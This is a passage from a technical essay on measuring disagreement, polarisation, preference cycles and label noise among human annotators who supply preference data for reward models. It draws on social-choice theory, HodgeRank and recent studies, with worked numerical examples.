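Rankings have the same problem. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) defines an antagonism election, in which half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse, and treats it as perfect polarisation. It also defines a uniformity election, in which every possible ranking is equally common. Every pair of candidates ties in both elections, so pairwise totals cannot distinguish them.

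A developer who knows which judgments came from the same person can distinguish two opposed camps from more scattered disagreement and from random answers. Suppose one camp ranks three responses ABC and the other ranks them CBA. Everyone who prefers A to B then also prefers B to C. In the uniformity election, where every ranking is equally common, only a third of those who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. Among people who answer by tossing a coin, half do.

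Statistical models can sometimes recover hidden groups without knowing who made each choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of several preference orders to choices made by language models, and recovers competing orders that look like incoherent cycles when combined. But no such method can recover two equally sized groups with opposite preferences from pooled comparisons, because the pooled data would be identical to data from an indifferent population.

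*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) calls an election polarised if its voters form two groups that agree internally but strongly disagree with each other. It leaves open how to measure conflict between three or more such groups.

### Mean resultant length

When a developer has estimated each annotator's direction as an arrow vᵢ of length one, the mean resultant length measures how far the arrows reinforce one another:

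R = ‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖ / n.

R is 1 when all the arrows point the same way and 0 when they cancel. Squaring the formula and multiplying out shows that R² is the average cosine of the angle between two annotators' arrows, taken over all ordered pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves.

R also limits how far one person can turn the group direction. The arrows add up to an arrow of length nR, and replacing one annotator's arrow changes the sum by at most 2. By the bound from the discussion of ties, the group direction turns by at most arcsin(2/(nR)) when nR is greater than 2. If k people change, 2k replaces 2. For 100 annotators this gives:

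| Mean resultant length | Largest turn if one person changes | Largest turn if five people change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4° | 7.2° |
| 0.5 | 2.3° | 11.5° |
| 0.2 | 5.7° | 30° |
| 0.05 | 24° | 180° |

In the earlier example of a group split 51 to 49, R is exactly 0.02, so one person switching sides produces a tie. If R is below 0.02, a single person can reverse the direction.

New recruits have a similar effect. If they make up a small share ε of the pool and their direction is θ degrees from the group's, they turn the group's direction by about ε · sin θ / R radians. *Robust estimation of location and concentration parameters for the von Mises-Fisher distribution* (2012) studies a standard model of directions on a sphere and combines the group's direction and its concentration into one vector. When directions are widely spread, an extra observation pulls this vector roughly towards itself,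 by a similar amount whatever the observation's direction. The vector is therefore fairly stable, like the average arrow, but its direction becomes unstable because the vector is short.

If 100 annotators have independent directions spread evenly around the circle, R² averages 1/100, so R is typically about 0.1. A measured value of 0.1 is then not evidence of a common direction. R is also close to zero when annotators form two opposed camps of equal size. Doubling every angle distinguishes the camps from an even spread. Directions of 0° and 180° both become 0°, since 360° is the same direction as 0°, so the camps' R rises to 1, while evenly spread directions stay evenly spread.

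R also depends on the units used to measure each quality. Two annotators with weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on length and formality are 90° apart, with an R of 0.71. If the developer measures formality in units ten times as large, the same preferences have weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10), and R rises to 0.995. One way to choose the units is to rescale the qualities so that the differences between compared responses are equally spread in every direction. The angle between two annotators' weights then reflects how often they would disagree on those comparisons.

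Some measures of spread are designed to limit the effect of outliers. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) examines how a small share of contaminated data affects several of them. These measures are better suited to faulty sensor readings, where outliers are errors, than to human preferences, where outliers may be people who disagree. If 90 annotators are at 0° and ten are at 180°, the median distance from the group direction is zero, so a measure based on the median would indicate perfect agreement.

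### Splitting margins into scores and a cycle

Suppose 60% of a population prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and A and C tie. A then beats B by 20 percentage points, and B beats C by 10. If these margins were differences between scores, A would have to beat C by 30 points instead of tying.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, splits such margins into a circular part and a part that scores can produce, with a method that electrical engineers use for currents in a circuit. We first add up the margins around the loop, from A over B to B over C to C over A. The total, called the spin, is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. A third of the spin is the circular part on each pair, and scores can produce whatever remains:

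| Pair | Margin | Circular part | Part from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A score of 1 for A and 0 for B and C gives the last column. The two parts are perpendicular as vectors, so their squared lengths add up to the sum of the squared margins, and the circular part accounts for 3/5 of that sum. Zwicker showed that the part from scores depends only on differences in Borda count.

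This example has a large circular part but no Condorcet cycle, because C's circular advantage over A exactly cancels A's lead in the scores, leaving the two tied. Zwicker says that strong Borda differences mask the cycle, which appears only when the circular part outweighs them on every pair.

Even one consistent person's ranking has a circular part. The ranking ABC gives margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for C over A. These sum to a spin of 1, so the circular part is 1/3 on each pair, or 1/9 of the total squared margins. It arises because A's margin over C is no bigger than A's margin over B. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contribute 1/3 in the same direction while their scores cancel, which leaves a pure cycle. The rankings ABC and CBA contribute 1/3 in opposite directions and their scores also cancel, so the circular part cannot be used to detect opposition.

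The size of the circular part also depends on how the developer records preferences. If everyone rates all three responses and each margin is the average difference between two responses' ratings, the circular part is always zero, because that average equals the difference between the two responses' average ratings. For example, if three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB and rate their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0, their pairwise votes form a pure cycle, but their average ratings are a three-way tie.

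### Missing comparisons and chance

Annotators rarely compare every pair equally often. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, extended the split to incomplete data in a method now called HodgeRank. Given a margin m_ij between responses i and j, and a weight w_ij for the number of comparisons, the method chooses scores s that minimise

Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − m_ij)².

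The circular part of the margins is the part these scores do not explain. Jiang and colleagues treat its size as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and stress that inconsistency need not come from error.

HodgeRank then divides the circular part in two. The curl comes from loops of three responses, such as A, B and C above. The harmonic part comes from longer loops around missing comparisons. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by the same margin, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D, all of the inconsistency is harmonic. The hole is in the record of which pairs annotators compared, not in the space of preferences. If they compare every pair, there is no harmonic part.

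Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl with a small harmonic part makes a ranking unreliable only among close competitors. In their example, food critics may disagree cyclically about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

Chance alone can produce a large circular share, so a large share is not enough to show conflict. With m responses, the margins have m(m − 1)/2 dimensions, and scores account for only m − 1 of them. If the margins are independent noise with equal variance, the circular part makes up (m − 2)/m of the squared margins on average, which is a third for three responses and 80% for ten. When two opposing camps are evenly matched, their preferences nearly cancel and the margins are almost entirely noise, so a developer could mistake their opposition for a cycle.

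The developer should therefore compare the spin with its standard error. With 100 separate labels per pair, each margin in the worked example has a standard error of about 1 unit. The spin of 3 has a standard error of about 1.7, which is too large to rule out chance. With 1,000 labels per pair, the spin's standard error falls to about 0.55, and the spin is clearly real.

For Bradley–Terry data, log-odds are a better scale than margins. If all annotators share one reward, the log-odds around any loop add up to zero, but the percentage margins usually don't. A nonzero sum doesn't prove that people want different things. Pooling annotators who rank responses identically but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another can also produce a nonzero sum, as in the earlier example with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4).

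### How likely are cycles?

The theorem by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as responses multiply gives an explicit rate. With n responses and at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds under impartial culture, in which each labeler independently draws one of the n! rankings with equal probability. It also holds under the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and a labeler fills each place in the ranking by drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants then depend on these bounds and on the number of labelers.

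Dividing the responses into separate groups of three shows where the exponential comes from. Under impartial culture, three labelers produce a cycle in a given group with probability 12/216, or about 5.6%. The groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is at most (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. Groups of three are also independent in the Luce model, and the bounds on the weights keep each group's chance of a cycle above a fixed minimum.

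A single cycle in a long list of responses is weak evidence of conflict, because a thousand responses contain about 166 million groups of three and the theorem requires only one of them to be cyclic. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, for three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings give a cycle.

Because of its assumptions, the theorem also doesn't show that people's values are cyclic. In the Luce model, the probability that a labeler ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward ln λ, so the expected preferences have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from drawing a finite panel. If a developer kept the list fixed and recruited more labelers, each majority would settle on the response with the larger weight, and the cycles would disappear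 unless some weights were equal. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on reward models, and it does show that one reward will usually contradict some majority of a small panel.

### Cycles inside trained reward models

Researchers have also added cycles to the reward model itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds of preferring y to y′ as

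r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is a separate cyclic term with c(y, y′) = −c(y′, y). In the simplest version, the model places each response on a circle, and c is proportional to the sine of the angle from y to y′. Three responses spaced 120° apart then beat one another like rock, paper and scissors.

The researchers tested the cyclic term by labeling existing responses so that three formed a cycle and a fourth beat all three. Their model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than a model without a separate reward. Because the researchers built the cycles into the data, the test shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't show whether annotators produce them.

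RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers. With a small language model, the combined model scored 57.63%, compared with 56.40% for the best alternative. With a larger one, it scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10%. These gains are hard to attribute to cyclic preferences because small design choices can have effects of a similar size. For example, a variant of the larger model without one of its constraints scored 71.25%.

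The size of c is also an imperfect measure of cyclicity. The split between reward and c works only if the responses' positions average to the centre of the circle, but Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model. When the average is off-centre, some responses win on average through c alone, an advantage that should be counted in their rewards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that c may contain some of this signal. A developer could correct for it by moving each response's average value of c into its reward before comparing the two parts.

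The amount of cyclicity a developer finds depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's excess loss (how far it falls short of perfect predictions) into two terms. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single reward can fit, even after the model merges responses it can't distinguish.

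In the paper's example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3. A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, which hides the cycle. A model given both features can distinguish all three, but the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero.

The best reward in both models is a constant, which predicts 50% for every pair and has an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison between different responses. Adding the second feature only moves this loss from the embedding term to the agreement term. More generally, a model with added features can still represent every reward it could before, so extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit to the pooled preferences.

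The paper nevertheless reports that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, both in synthetic data and in datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and votes on chatbot answers. When each representation contains the previous one, as in the synthetic data, that pattern must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. The finding that agreement cost rises with the number of features is more useful for measurement, because it means that a low agreement cost may reflect a coarse model rather than a population that agrees.

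### Finding which people disagree

HodgeRank shows which responses are involved in an inconsistency, but not which people. Sargsyan (2026), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, identifies the people using a sheaf, a mathematical structure that attaches data to each part of a network and can be used to check whether the data match where the parts meet. Each person is a point in the network and has a ranking of the responses they have seen. A link joins two people who have seen some of the same responses. The Obstruction Locus is the set of links between people who rank their shared responses differently, and the Incompatibility Index is the number of those links.

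If 100 people rank the same list and split evenly between two rankings, 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 4,950 links are in conflict. With a 90–10 split, 900 links are in conflict. But the index doesn't measure the size of a disagreement. If each of the 100 people swapped a different pair of neighbouring responses in an otherwise shared ranking, all 4,950 links would be in conflict, even though the group nearly agreed. Sargsyan designed the method mainly for combining partial rankings that are supposed to match, such as the results of several search engines, where any mismatch is a fault to repair.

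An index of zero doesn't guarantee a common ranking. Suppose one person has seen only responses A and B and prefers A, another has seen only B and C and prefers B, and a third has seen only C and A and prefers C. No two people have seen the same pair, so no link is in conflict, but their preferences form a cycle. Sargsyan detects such cases by merging people into a single point and looking for a ranking that satisfies all of them. A computer can check this quickly by drawing an arrow from each preferred response to the less preferred one and searching for a cycle.

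### Noise or conflict?

All these measures assume that labels express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many do not, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with language models, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had scored both, and in 20% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

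In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts from it that had the same meaning but different wording, and found that the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

They also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges very different scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. Because the cases were all inconsistent answers, these proportions don't show how common either problem is among labels in general.

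Repeated labels let a developer estimate how much disagreement is noise. Suppose a share p of all judgments favour A over B, and people who answer the question twice give the same answer a share s of the time. If a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's own tendency to choose A, the variance of the labels splits exactly:

p(1 − p) = (1 − s)/2 + variance between people.

The term (1 − s)/2 is the variance from noise within people, and the rest of the variance is conflict between them. If two opposed camps have reward gaps of 3 and −3, each person chooses their favourite 95% of the time and repeats an answer 91% of the time. With p = 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and noise is 0.045, so conflict accounts for 82% of the total. If people repeated their answers only 60% of the time, conflict would account for 20%. If people remember their first answer, s will be too high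 and the method will overstate conflict.

Noise also lowers the mean resultant length, because errors in the estimated directions make people look further apart. A developer can correct for this by estimating each person's direction twice, from separate halves of their labels. On the circle, if the errors are independent, symmetric and equally large for everyone, they shrink the average cosine between different people's estimates and the average cosine between the same person's two estimates by the same factor. Dividing the first average by the second therefore removes the effect of noise. If the first average is 0.2 and the second is 0.25, the corrected cosine is 0.8, so people mostly agree. If the second is 0.9 instead, the corrected cosine is only 0.22, so most of the disagreement is real.

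Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so in PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, which the researchers interpret as a directional bias in unstable judgments. But the scale's upper limit could also produce this pattern, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then favour strict annotators over those who distinguish between degrees of harm. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

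Annotators can answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. Someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" and someone who reads it as "emotionally supportive" may each repeat their own answers perfectly when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences, which a developer can resolve by rewriting the question.

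*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures on data that record who made each judgment. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, ranked four AI-generated images for each prompt. The study covered nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. The researchers measured how similarly designers ranked the images, how decisive the majorities were and how often majority preferences formed a cycle, then compared the results with what would be expected from five people ranking at random.

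Rankings on every criterion differed from random on at least two of the three measures, but agreement was only moderate, close to that in datasets on sushi and films. Majority cycles were no more common than the 21.1% expected by chance on any criterion. Each designer's six comparisons for a prompt never formed a cycle, although random choices would avoid a cycle only 24 times in 64. The designers seem to have had real but different tastes, which rarely produced majority cycles. The lack of cycles in individual designers' choices is only weak evidence that their tastes are stable, because they compared all the images for a prompt in one session and could remember their earlier choices.

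A forced choice can also make people seem to disagree when they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged whether each response was acceptable on its own. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

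That figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged (65%). If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that several answers were valid. Chua and colleagues report that some rejected alternatives reflected coherent local or cultural views.

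Separate ratings are still a useful addition to forced choices. When a pair splits 50–50, a developer can combine them with repeated questions to distinguish several explanations:

| Explanation for a 50–50 split | Same person repeats their choice | Finds both responses acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | Usually | Rarely |
| Everyone likes both equally | Half the time | Usually |
| Everyone dislikes both equally | Half the time | Rarely |
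| Two camps with mild preferences between good answers | More than half the time | Usually |

The case for more than one reward is clear only when opposing groups reject each other's answers. If everyone accepts both answers, a developer can use either without overriding anyone.

### Why contractibility is not a statistic

None of these numbers shows whether a preference space is contractible. That depends on which preferences the developer allows, and a finite sample can't determine that set. For example, the same hundred annotators, spread evenly around a circle, could come from the whole circle, which is not contractible, or from the circle with one unoccupied direction removed, which is contractible.

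A program can look for holes in a cloud of data points by joining points within a chosen distance of each other. A hundred points evenly spaced around a circle join into a ring when that distance is a little over 3.6°, but stay separate when it is smaller. The result describes the sample at the chosen distance and does not prove that annotators could hold every preference between the sampled ones.

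A group can also have a high mean resultant length in a space that is not contractible, or a low one in a space that is. If all current annotators lie within 10° of one another on the circle, averaging works well for them. But if the developer allows future annotators to hold any direction on the circle, no rule can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous for every group that might arrive. On the disc, the average satisfies all three conditions for every group, but two opposed camps of equal size still produce a tie.
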